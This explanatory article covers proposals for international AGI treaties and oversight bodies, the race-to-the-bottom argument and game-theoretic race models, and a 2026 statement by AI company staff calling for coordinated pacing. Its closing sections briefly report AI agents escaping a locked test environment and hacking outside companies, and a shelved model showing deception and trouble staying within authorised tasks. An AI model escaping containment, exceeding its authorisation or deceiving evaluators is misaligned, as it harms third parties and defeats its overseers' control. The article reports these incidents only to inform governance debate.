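# Public support for international treaties and regulatory bodies to govern AGI, and the race-to-the-bottom argument

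## What an AGI treaty would be, and the argument from a race to the bottom

An AGI treaty would bind states under international law to limit or supervise the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most human intellectual work at least as well as people can. No such treaty exists. Most proposals for one include an international body to study, inspect, license or run the most advanced systems. The usual justification is that companies and states are competing to build AGI first, that each will cut safety work to keep up with the others, and that none can slow down alone without falling behind. In surveys in many countries, people say they want advanced AI regulated, and many favour international regulation, though not always for that reason.

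### AGI, superintelligence and frontier AI

Definitions of AGI agree that it must handle a wide range of tasks but differ on how well it must perform them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a system that matches or beats people on all or nearly all cognitive tasks. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) includes only most tasks, but requires the level of the most competent humans. An older standard from expert surveys, "high-level machine intelligence", requires only the level of a typical human in most professions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) attributes much of the apparent disagreement about when AGI will arrive to differences like these. A few writers hold that it is already here. A treaty that banned "AGI" without specifying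 a test for it would leave its members arguing over whether anyone had broken the treaty.

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost all intellectual tasks. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, defines it more strictly, as a system more capable than large organisations of people. Superintelligence could follow soon after AGI, because AI that can do AI research can help build its successors. Some proposals therefore aim to prevent superintelligence without restricting AGI itself.

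Frontier AI means the most capable systems at a given time, so which systems qualify changes over time. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), led by Chinese and British researchers, defines it by capability and sets no fixed threshold. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that California's Senate Bill 53 classes a model as "frontier" if its training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. An inspector can check a numerical threshold, which is an advantage in a treaty, but the threshold becomes outdated. Developers now also improve models by letting them use more computing power while they answer, and a training threshold doesn't count that computing power.

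### What makes a treaty different

Under international law, a written agreement between states is a treaty if they intend it to be legally binding, whatever they call it. A state that ignores a treaty breaches international law, even if no court or police force can do much about it. A declaration is not legally binding. In the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, governments at a British summit recognised that particular safety risks arise at the frontier of AI. The summit led to a series of scientific reports, but nobody had to stop or change anything. Governments commit to even less in a dialogue, such as the United Nations dialogue on AI, where they agree only to meet and talk.

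Voluntary commitments mostly come from companies. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated "Frontier AI Safety Frameworks", which describe how they will manage risks as their models grow more capable. A company can rewrite its own framework, and Bengio and colleagues found limited evidence on how well such measures work in the long run.

A treaty can be legally binding without giving its parties a way to check each other's compliance. States negotiated inspections into the Chemical Weapons Convention with great difficulty. They tried and failed to do the same for the Biological Weapons Convention, which binds its members but has no inspectorate. A treaty on AI also doesn't necessarily limit what anyone may build. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, for example, concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and contains no such limit.

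### Four kinds of international body

Proposals borrow heavily from existing organisations. In 2023, Maas and Villalobos counted seven institutional models in the literature, and *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) names the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as one of the most common examples. Most proposals fall into four types.

| Type | What it would do for AI | Usual pattern | Main difficulty |
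|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | Assess capabilities and risks, and publish what experts agree on | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | Thin research base; political pressure |
| Inspection agency | Check data centres and large training runs against agreed limits | IAEA | States fear for their secrets |
| Licensing or standards body | Set safety rules and certify those who meet them | International Civil Aviation Organization | Rules take longer to write than models take to build |
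| Joint laboratory | Pool researchers, money and computing power | CERN, the European particle physics laboratory | Access to company models; loss of talent elsewhere |

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) puts standards and monitoring inside a single organisation. It helps to consider the two separately, because a state might accept common standards but refuse inspectors. Monitoring ranges from mild to intrusive. Under the Paris climate agreement, states report on themselves. The International Civil Aviation Organization checks whether countries have adopted and enforced proper rules, and the International Atomic Energy Agency sends inspectors into facilities.

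The IAEA is a popular model in AI proposals, but it has less power than that popularity suggests. Its inspectors look for secret nuclear work and report to a 35-member board, which can refer a state to the UN Security Council. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) explains that the agency cannot itself act against the state. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) describes an AI version that might keep a register of approved operators, inspect the sites where developers train models and require live technical reports from systems in use.

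Standards bodies can have more power than they appear to. States close their airspace to flights from countries without the aviation organisation's certification, and they could similarly bar AI products from uncertified countries. "CERN for AI" is the vaguest of the four labels. Some use it to mean shared research on safety, while others want the laboratory to build and run the most advanced systems, which would mean competing with private developers or replacing them.

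### The race to the bottom

A race to the bottom is a competition in which each party lowers its safety standards because the others might, and all end up worse off. Applied to AGI, the argument runs:

1. Making an advanced system safe takes time and money that a developer could spend on making it more capable.
2. Whoever builds AGI first gains a large advantage over everyone who comes later.
3. No developer or state can count on its rivals to wait while it does the safety work.
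4. Each therefore cuts safety to avoid losing, including those that would rather not.
5. A party that slows down alone gives up its place without removing the danger, so only a joint limit, which each party can check the others are keeping, relieves the pressure.

The race-to-the-bottom argument, which theorists have also modeled formally, is that competition can lead AI companies to cut safety work even when they have good intentions. Suppose one company shortens its safety testing to release a model sooner. Its competitors feel pressure to do the same. If they do, *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out, every company spends less on safety than it wanted to, and their relative positions stay roughly the same. OpenAI anticipated this problem in its charter, where it expressed concern about "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions" (quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab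 Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, 2025).

Some behavioural evidence supports step 4. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants raced an opponent and chose between safe and unsafe development. They responded to the opponent's last move and to their own position, and those who had fallen behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. Attitudes to risk alone did not explain the pattern. The game was idealised, though, and real developers also answer to courts, customers and insurers.

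The first premise is open to attack on this point. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which takes the danger seriously, concedes that competition need not reduce safety, because legal liability and the commercial value of reliable systems can encourage developers to be careful. One expert quoted in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 specialists, thought developers would want to avoid an AI version of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident for fear of the backlash, and suggested they insure one another and police each other through the insurer. These incentives work best for harms that people can trace to a company, and poorly for diffuse or delayed harms that fall on outsiders or for a loss of control so severe that nobody is left to sue.

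For the second premise to hold, governments need only believe that the first state to reach superintelligence could dominate the rest, because that belief will lead them to race even if it is wrong. Some analysts think it is right. Others answer that spies would soon erase the lead, or that countermeasures could protect a rival's nuclear deterrent. Belief matters in a similar way for the third premise. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to superintelligence, and they read Washington's repeated loosening of chip export controls as a sign that the United States has not consistently raced either. But they warn that China may feel compelled to start if the American account of a race becomes widely accepted.

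The weakest step in the argument is the last, from the claim that all parties are cutting safety to the claim that only a verified international limit would help. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that the United States should build a healthy lead and then use part of it for safety work. Rendall and colleagues reply that this assumes China would do nothing as it fell behind, and that the American government would choose to use its lead that way. They recommend both unilateral safety measures and cooperation, and think shared safety research might succeed where stricter agreements fail. They also argue that any limit based on hardware has a problem in the long run, because better algorithms will probably let people build superintelligence on widely available machines. The race-to-the-bottom argument is a good reason to think acting alone is hard, but whether a treaty would work depends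 mostly on verification.

A second version of the argument is often also called a race to the bottom. In this version, governments compete for investment and talent by weakening their rules. Sargent and colleagues give this as a main reason for multinational oversight, since developers can shift their activity to less restrictive places. The two versions call for different remedies. If the problem is that developers or states cut safety to be first, only a few parties matter. About nine in ten of the notable models of 2024 came from the United States or China, so an agreement between those two would cover most of the field. Competition between governments to weaken their rules calls for a common minimum standard with wide membership, because developers can move to a single country that stays out. Such a standard may not limit capabilities at all. Politicians combine the two versions when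 they oppose a domestic safety law on the grounds that it would give a competitor the lead.

### Other reasons to want international rules

People can favour an international body without having heard the race-to-the-bottom argument. They may worry that a company could train a model in one country and injure people in another, whose laws cannot reach the developer. They may also distrust the companies, which know what went wrong in their own tests and do not always have to disclose it.

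Others distrust their own government. In an Ipsos survey of 30 countries, reported in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), 54% of respondents trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly. The United States had the lowest figure, at 31%, compared with 81% in Singapore. The Pew Research Center asked a similar question about regulating AI "effectively" and found 44% in the United States, so the level depends on the survey. Low trust at home is not a clear reason to favour a treaty either, because the same government would negotiate it.

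Some people also fear that one country will dominate. Across 25 countries in the Pew survey, a median of 53% trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, 37% trusted the United States, and 27% trusted China. People outside the two leading powers may see an international body as their only way to have a say. The same fear can lead people in the United States and China to conclude that their own country needs to win the race.

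### What different survey questions can show

The simplest survey questions ask people whether they agree with a statement or how important something is. In the Ipsos survey, 79% agreed that products using AI should have to disclose it. Such questions show whether people resist an idea, but reveal little about how highly they prioritize it. Some respondents agree with most statements. They also don't have to choose between goals, so someone can rate both overseeing AI and national leadership in AI ten out of ten.

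A trade-off question makes people choose between two such goods. A survey by Ipsos and Google asked which mattered more, advancing science, medicine and other fields through AI innovation or protecting affected industries through regulation, and 58% chose innovation while 41% chose regulation. That is a poor result for regulation only if people want regulation to protect industries, and the answer might well have been different if the second option had been preventing catastrophic accidents. Trade-off questions about treaties usually set safety against a lead over China.

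In a conjoint experiment, respondents see two proposals and choose one. The researchers vary the features at random, so one agreement might include inspections and have China as a member, while the other has neither but costs less. From thousands of these choices, they can estimate how much each feature affects a proposal's chances of being chosen. This is the best of the four methods for learning what kind of agreement people prefer, and it can reveal preferences that respondents wouldn't think to state. It doesn't by itself show that a majority wants any agreement, because respondents who dislike both proposals usually still have to pick one.

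The last kind gives respondents arguments for and against before asking their opinion. It suits AGI treaties because few people have thought about them, and their first reactions may change during a political campaign. If support holds after respondents have read the best objections, it is firmer than a percentage alone can show. But the result depends on who wrote the arguments and how well, and the briefing leaves respondents better informed than the voters they represent.

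## A formal model of a technology race in which safety costs speed

The pressure on competing developers to cut safety depends on how many are racing, how much each minds losing, and how much faster they can go by taking more risk. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) puts these factors into a simple model that most later work extends or disputes.

### The set-up

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a number drawn at random between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. Each then picks a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability plus (1 − *s*), and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone, whatever safety levels the losers chose.

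A team values its own safe success at 1, a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, where *e* stands for enmity. A team doesn't care who wins if *e* = 0, and considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster if *e* = 1. The model excludes teams that would prefer the disaster.

The larger μ is, the more ability counts compared with recklessness. A team that drops every precaution adds 1 to its score. That rarely changes who wins if μ is 10, but it almost always decides the winner if μ is 0.1.

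### When no team knows its capability

In the first case, no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. The authors thought this was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. All the teams then face the same decision, and the model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

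If every team picks the same *s*, each wins with probability 1/*n*. Now let one team lower its safety by a tiny amount ε.

1. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ.
2. Winning in a rival's place is worth *s* × *e* to it, because the winner's AI is safe with probability *s*, and a safe win of its own is worth *e* more than a rival's. The gain is therefore ε*se*/μ.
3. The team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk ε of disaster. The cost is ε/*n*.

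The team stops cutting safety when the gain from cutting further equals the loss, which gives *s* = μ/(*ne*). If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. Safety doesn't fall to zero because the gain in step 2 shrinks as *s* falls, since winning is worth less when every team is reckless.

With μ = 1, the results are:

| Teams | Enmity | Safety level | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
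| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |

In the first row, both teams gave up safety and gained nothing. Each still wins half the time, but its chance of a safe win has fallen from 50% to 25%. However, if one team stays at *s* = 1, the other does best by cutting its safety to about 0.82. It then wins two races in three, and its chance of a safe win rises from 50% to 54%, while the careful team's falls to 33%. This gives the careful team reason to cut its own safety, and the cuts continue until both teams reach 0.5.

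In the last row, two teams that would mind a rival's success only half as much as they would mind a disaster don't cut safety at all. In this version of the model, the race to the bottom starts only when *n* × *e* is greater than μ, so someone who invokes it needs to argue that there are enough rivals, with enough hostility between them, to exceed that threshold.

### Why more information can raise the risk

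Armstrong and colleagues then let the teams learn more, first about their own capability and then about everyone's. Their formulas give these risks for two teams:

| Case | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 1, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| μ = 1, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| μ = 2, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Teams that know they are weak cut safety the most, because they know they can probably win only by taking risks. When all capabilities are public, the leader's safety level is its lead over the runner-up divided by the enmity, *e*, up to a maximum of 1. A leader with a large enough lead can therefore be completely safe. If *e* is 1 and the runner-up is only 0.1 behind, however, the leader keeps a safety level of 0.1 and runs a 90% risk of disaster.

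In this model, ignorance is never more dangerous than knowledge, though knowing about rivals isn't always worse than knowing only about oneself, as the middle row shows. This isn't a good argument against inspections under a treaty, because the teams in the model choose once, at the same time, and have no agreement to check. They can use information about a rival only to race better.

### What a merger, shared benefits or a treaty would change

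With five teams, enmity at 1 and μ at 1, the risk is 80%. Merging the teams into two projects lowers *n* and cuts the risk to 50%. Sharing the benefits lowers *e*, because a team that will receive part of a rival's gains has less reason to mind losing. Halving enmity among the five teams cuts the risk to 60%, and combining this with the merger removes it. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the model to one benefit-sharing scheme, in which developers promise in advance to share any enormous profits from AI.

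Mergers generally make the race safer, but if teams know only their own capability and μ is high, having more teams can reduce the danger. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals.

A treaty on safety standards sets *s* directly and needn't change *n*, *e* or μ. If all five teams kept *s* at 0.9, the risk would be 10%. But they would still be tempted to cheat, as the two teams above were, so the parties would need a way to verify compliance. A treaty that also shared benefits would rely less on inspectors, because once *n* × *e* falls to μ or below, a team in the no-information case gains nothing by cutting safety, even without inspection.

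In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) model a bargain between two states in which the laggard gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The bargain can be self-enforcing, but when the rewards of being ahead are high, it works only if the gap between the two states falls within a certain range.

Nobody can do much about μ, which depends on the technology, but Armstrong and colleagues suggest steering research towards approaches in which risk-taking brings little advantage.

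### What later models add or reverse

In the original model by Armstrong and colleagues, the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck. Two states race to build a dangerous military technology, and a parameter called decisiveness measures how reliably better performance leads to victory. When decisiveness is close to zero, the race is nearly a coin toss and cutting safety gives neither state an advantage, so neither cuts it. As decisiveness grows without limit, the results converge on those of the original model. Races are therefore likely to be safer early on, when nobody knows what will work, and more dangerous near the end.

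Luck also changes the result about information. States that learn their capabilities are far apart compete less, while states that learn they are close cut their precautions sharply. In the paper's simulation with enmity at 0.9, public knowledge of both sides' capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge when decisiveness is above about 6, and safer when it is below that.

Emery-Xu and colleagues' historical cases include the missile race of the late 1950s. The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly in response. When the United States learned of the mistake in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues think credible Soviet disclosure might have prevented the build-up. This is plausible, but they chose one case for each combination of circumstances, so the cases illustrate the model more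 than they test it.

In their model, more enmity never makes a race safer. They point out that the United States probably wouldn't have taken the same risks to build an atomic bomb if its rival had been Britain instead of Germany. They also note that the Manhattan Project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose, which a model based only on fear of losing doesn't explain.

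In the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), states can wait until they understand a technology better. A laggard holds back between moderate rivals unless it catches up, but between bitter rivals a fairly capable laggard gambles. In the bitter case, the shared risk falls if the laggard draws level. Safety improvements in this model can also partly or wholly cancel themselves out, because a state may deploy a safer technology more recklessly. This weakens the case for the proposal by Rendall and colleagues that rivals begin with shared safety research, but doesn't defeat it, because the effect is strongest when states have so far avoided the riskiest versions of the technology.

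The finding about laggards fits the experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, where players who had fallen behind chose unsafe development more often. That evidence is weaker than it first looks, because the pattern came from an exploratory analysis after both preregistered hypotheses had failed. Raising the maximum risk of a setback from 60% to 90% made no significant difference to how often players chose the unsafe option.

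Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, ask when a race needs regulation at all. They simulate a population of developers who imitate whichever strategies pay best. Unsafe developers move faster but may suffer a setback that wipes out their gains. If they move 1.5 times as fast and the prize is close, there are three possibilities:

- Above a 78% risk of a setback, developers choose safety without any regulation.
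- Between 33% and 78%, they would all be better off safe, but unsafe development spreads anyway.
- Below 33%, unsafe development is better for the developers as a group.

In the model, regulation helps only when the risk is in the middle range, and it does harm when the risk is lower. This is a useful warning that a limit can be wrong for the level of risk. But the calculation counts only the racers' payoffs. Han and colleagues found the same ranges when the racers shared the setback among themselves, but that is still very different from a disaster that harms billions of people outside the race. A 30% risk of such a disaster would hardly be a reason to leave developers alone.

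*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also examines the effect of the number of competitors. Firms in the model divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and more goes to speed when the same total is spread over more firms. Above a critical market size, firms race even though the expected value of reaching AGI is negative for them.

The biggest change comes from letting developers watch each other and respond. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time while safety research advances at its own steady rate. Disaster becomes possible only when the leading firm's capability runs ahead of safety research, and it ends both firms' profits. The outcome depends on how high the hazard is:

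- When it is low, racing is an equilibrium and lasting joint pacing isn't.
- When it is intermediate, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- When it is high, pacing is an equilibrium and all-out racing isn't.

The lower cutoff is (1 − *g*)(α − β) and the upper one is (1 − *g*)α, where *g* is the speed of safety research relative to the firms' top speed, α is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. With *g* = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Faster safety research lowers both. The distance between them is (1 − *g*)β, so firms can get stuck in the wrong equilibrium because each firm's progress hurts the other. Between the cutoffs, both firms would earn more if both paced, but neither can bring that about by slowing down on its own.

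In this model, secrecy is dangerous because a firm that can hide its internal systems until release can build a lead before its rival reacts. The longer it can hide them, the harder it is to sustain pacing at intermediate hazards. *Racing to the Precipice* reaches the opposite conclusion about secrecy, but this result is more relevant to a treaty because parties to a treaty do respond to what they learn. Transparency can't help, though, if the hazard is below the lower cutoff. And since the firms count only their own lost profits, a hazard they consider low could be far too high for everyone else.

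### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

Much of the dispute over whether states could agree to slow down is about which of two simple games they are playing. In each cell below, the first number is State A's payoff and the second is State B's.

**Prisoner's dilemma**

| | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A rushes** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

**Stag hunt**

| | B is careful | B rushes |
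|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A rushes** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

The second game is called the stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. The two games' payoff tables differ only in the reward for rushing while the other side is careful.

In the prisoner's dilemma, A gets more by rushing, whatever B does. A gets 4 instead of 3 if B is careful, and 1 instead of 0 if B rushes. A promise from B to be careful doesn't help, because A gets the most by rushing when B keeps its word. An agreement therefore needs enforcement. Cheating gains a state one point, so the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught has to exceed one. If the penalty is four points, inspectors must catch more than one cheat in four. When the game repeats, the threat of a renewed race can act as the penalty.

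In the stag hunt, A does best by copying B. If B is careful with probability *q*, A's average payoff is 3*q* from being careful and 1 + *q* from rushing, so being careful is at least as good when *q* is 50% or more. A state that trusts the other to be careful has no motive to cheat, so each state mainly needs assurance, which might come from inspections or from visible steps that would be hard to fake.

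Assurance can still be hard to provide. Suppose A loses five points, instead of scoring zero, if it is careful while B rushes. The game is still a stag hunt, but A now has to be about 86% sure that B will be careful before it makes sense for A to be careful too. A government that is very afraid of losing may want almost as much verification in a stag hunt as in a prisoner's dilemma.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the AI arms race as a prisoner's dilemma. According to the paper, states care about their capability relative to a rival's, and strategic defeat is an immediate danger while losing control of AI is a future one. Each state therefore cuts its work on alignment (making AI act as its developers intend) to the bare minimum.

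*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that racing defeats its own purpose. It accepts the racers' premises for the sake of argument: superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and states act rationally to survive. But a system powerful enough to overwhelm a superpower's armed forces would also threaten the state that built it if that state lost control. Rivals who expected a state to build such a system would have reason to attack first. Even a controlled system could give a few people enough power to end democracy at home. On these premises, each state prefers mutual restraint and races only if it expects the other to, so avoiding a race depends on trust between them.

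The online essay *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* calculates how risky superintelligence must be for building it alone to be worse for a state than a joint pause. It values a joint pause at zero. A state that builds alone gains *W* if the system is safe and loses *D* if it isn't, so the pause is better when the probability of disaster is greater than *W*/(*W* + *D*). That threshold is 10% if disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. The harm from losing the race doesn't enter the formula, because the builder doesn't lose the race in either case. It does matter when a state decides how sure it must be that its rival will also pause.

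Racing can be rational even if disaster would harm the winner too. Disaster harms the winner in Armstrong and colleagues' model, but teams with enough enmity still cut safety because each small cut raises their chance of winning. Whether racing is rational depends on how large the risk is and whether leaders regard a rival's victory as nearly as bad as catastrophe. *The Selfish Moratorium*, by the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, claims only that a moratorium on superintelligence can serve a state's own interest under particular conditions, and leaves open whether those conditions hold today.

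Two governments can also disagree about which game they are in. If one puts the chance of losing control of AGI at 20% and the other at 0.1%, the first may want a joint pause while the second wants to race whatever the first does. The first then has no good reason to hold back. Evidence about the danger may therefore help an agreement as much as inspectors would, if both sides accept that evidence.

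Trust matters even when both sides take the danger seriously. In an earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) show that at high risk a firm wants to stop if and only if its rival stops. If each firm has too little confidence that the other is rational, and learns that the other has stopped only after a delay, every equilibrium ends in disaster. The stag hunt seems to better describe a race to superintelligence among people who believe they could lose control of it. The prisoner's dilemma better fits everyday corner-cutting, where the developer keeps the profit and outsiders bear most of the harm.

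### When governments compete by weakening rules

The other version of the race to the bottom, in which governments relax their rules to attract business, can be tested against a longer record. The strongest evidence for it comes from corporate tax. Across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, the average statutory rate fell from about 32% in 2000 to under 24% in the early 2020s. The economists Michael Devereux, Ben Lockwood and Michela Redoano found in 2008 that governments responded to each other's rates, and that competition grew stronger as countries removed controls on the movement of capital. Revenue held up better than rates, partly because profits grew and governments allowed fewer deductions.

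In 2021, more than 130 countries and territories agreed on a minimum tax of 15% for large multinational companies. If one country taxes a company's profits below that rate, others can collect the difference, so a country gains little by staying out. Even so, the United States turned against the agreement in 2025, and the other G7 governments agreed to exempt US-based groups from central parts of it.

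Environmental rules give the theory less support. Strict rules can push industry elsewhere. Michael Greenstone estimated in 2002 that American counties under tighter air-quality rules lost about 590,000 jobs over 15 years, relative to counties under looser ones. But a race to the bottom also requires governments to respond by weakening their rules, and there is much less evidence that they generally do. For most industries, the cost of controlling pollution is small compared with wages, transport and access to customers, and voters often want clean air.

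Sometimes trade raises standards instead of lowering them. California set tougher limits on car emissions than the rest of the United States, and other states adopted them. Manufacturers who had already redesigned their cars for California's large market had less reason to resist the same rules elsewhere. The political scientist David Vogel named this the "California effect", and the legal scholar Anu Bradford later described a similar "Brussels effect" for European Union rules on matters such as chemicals and data privacy. Aseem Prakash and Matthew Potoski found in 2006 that companies were more likely to adopt an international standard for environmental management if it was already common in the countries they exported to.

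AI has features of both cases. Researchers and investment can move, as profits can, but developers also want to sell in Europe and the United States and will accept a good deal of regulation to do so. A few large markets could therefore impose a minimum standard on commercial AI without waiting for every country to sign a treaty. This leverage applies only to products sold across borders, so it wouldn't cover an advanced model that a company keeps in-house to speed up its own research or that a government builds for its military.

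## AI company staff ask for international pacing: the statement of July 2026

On 28 July 2026, more than a thousand employees of AI companies signed a statement about this in-house use of AI, in which models do the research that produces the next models. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) is three paragraphs long, and its only request is that the US government support international work on "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development. Pacing means limiting how fast the most capable systems advance, without necessarily stopping them.

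According to the statement, the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. Nobody knows how much that would speed up progress, but AI might advance faster than people can understand or control it, and society may then need to buy time. Yet companies and countries feel strong pressure from their rivals not to slow down alone, and the tools for slowing everyone down together don't exist.

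The signatories made most of the race-to-the-bottom argument when they wrote that competition discourages companies from slowing down. They didn't write that any company had shortened its safety tests or dropped a precaution because of a rival, which would complete the argument but is harder for outsiders to find out.

As The Decoder pointed out, the statement calls for the ability to slow AI development if necessary, not for a stop or a pause. People with very different views could therefore sign it, as the comments collected in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* show. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, thinks the world may soon want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development. Another OpenAI employee, who posts as viemccoy, signed despite opposing a stop and promised to fight any permanent pause. Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, didn't know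 whether slowing down would ever be necessary, but thought it negligent to have no plan for it.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants a halt, complained that the statement played down the danger. It opens by saying that a good future "is not guaranteed", whereas he says experts disagree over whether the chance of AI destroying civilisation is 2–20% or above 90%. He would have asked for the option to *stop* before automated research accelerates out of control. Mowshowitz also preferred that version, but thought the word "stop" would have lost the statement a lot of signatures. He is probably right, so the number of signatures measures support for having the option rather than for using it.

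### Who signed

A copy of the list saved on the first day, akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. The count rose to 1,224 a day later and 1,324 by 2 August, when Willison (2026) wrote about it, and has since reached 1,386. Nearly all the signatories so far signed within a week.

The signatories include the chief scientists of OpenAI (Jakub Pachocki), Meta AI (Shengjia Zhao) and Thinking Machines (John Schulman), Google DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. xAI was notably absent. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement as companies, though OpenAI was more guarded, saying only that AI development might one day accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it.

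Andrew Trask, whose figures Mowshowitz quotes, compared the early signatures with the number of employees each company had on LinkedIn:

| Company | Share who signed | Signatures | Employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,567 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,473 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,219 |

About 4% of staff at the three companies had signed the statement. The share was much higher among senior researchers, apparently because the organisers concentrated on them. The rest may have disagreed, feared for their jobs or never seen the statement, so the signatures can't substitute for a survey of the industry.

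### What the testimony is worth

In the formal models, developers want to win and will take risks to do so. The signatories are in a position to know whether this is true of real developers, and several went further in their personal comments than the shared text did. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote that competitive pressure rewards whoever will move fastest and accept the most risk. Carroll feared an international race to the bottom that no nation would win. Their colleague Geoff Penington wrote that he used to wish big improvements in training were easier to find, but now half wished they were harder.

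Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) also lists several alarming events that preceded the staff statement. In June, Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude now wrote more than 80% of its internal code, and called for a globally coordinated way to pause. On 21 July, a week before the statement, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies. In September, the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws cited incidents like these in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026) and backed coordinated pacing. The lawmakers relied on published reports, so they add political support more than independent evidence.

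The claim that nobody can slow down alone gives the people who make it an excuse to carry on. When Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, warned in November about the speed of progress, Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, sarcastically wished for someone who could do something about it, implying that Altman himself could.

A more serious charge is regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. A limit on the frontier could protect the leading companies from competitors who are catching up. Altman has said that OpenAI helped to shape the statement's wording. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) acknowledged that people accuse Anthropic of capture, but argued that coordinated pacing would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI", which a sceptic would expect the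 head of a leading company to want. Willison describes a related dispute from the same month over a letter defending open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Anthropic didn't sign the letter, saying it had never advocated banning such models, but it called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, the practice of training a model on a competitor's outputs. That crackdown would protect Anthropic's business as well as public safety.

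But the signatories work for competing companies, and a freeze would hurt those that are well behind the leaders. A cap on the most advanced systems would also restrict the leaders first, whereas the usual complaint about regulatory capture is that paperwork crushes small firms. The conflict of interest is a good reason to distrust the companies' choice of rules, but a weaker reason to doubt that they feel competitive pressure, which their critics generally take for granted. Since a company looking for an excuse would describe that pressure in the same words, it makes sense to look at what the companies did.

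### What companies did on their own

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, as Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, who signed the statement, said the model had not met the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. Customers don't want a model like that either, so the decision is as consistent with ordinary commercial caution as with self-sacrifice. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

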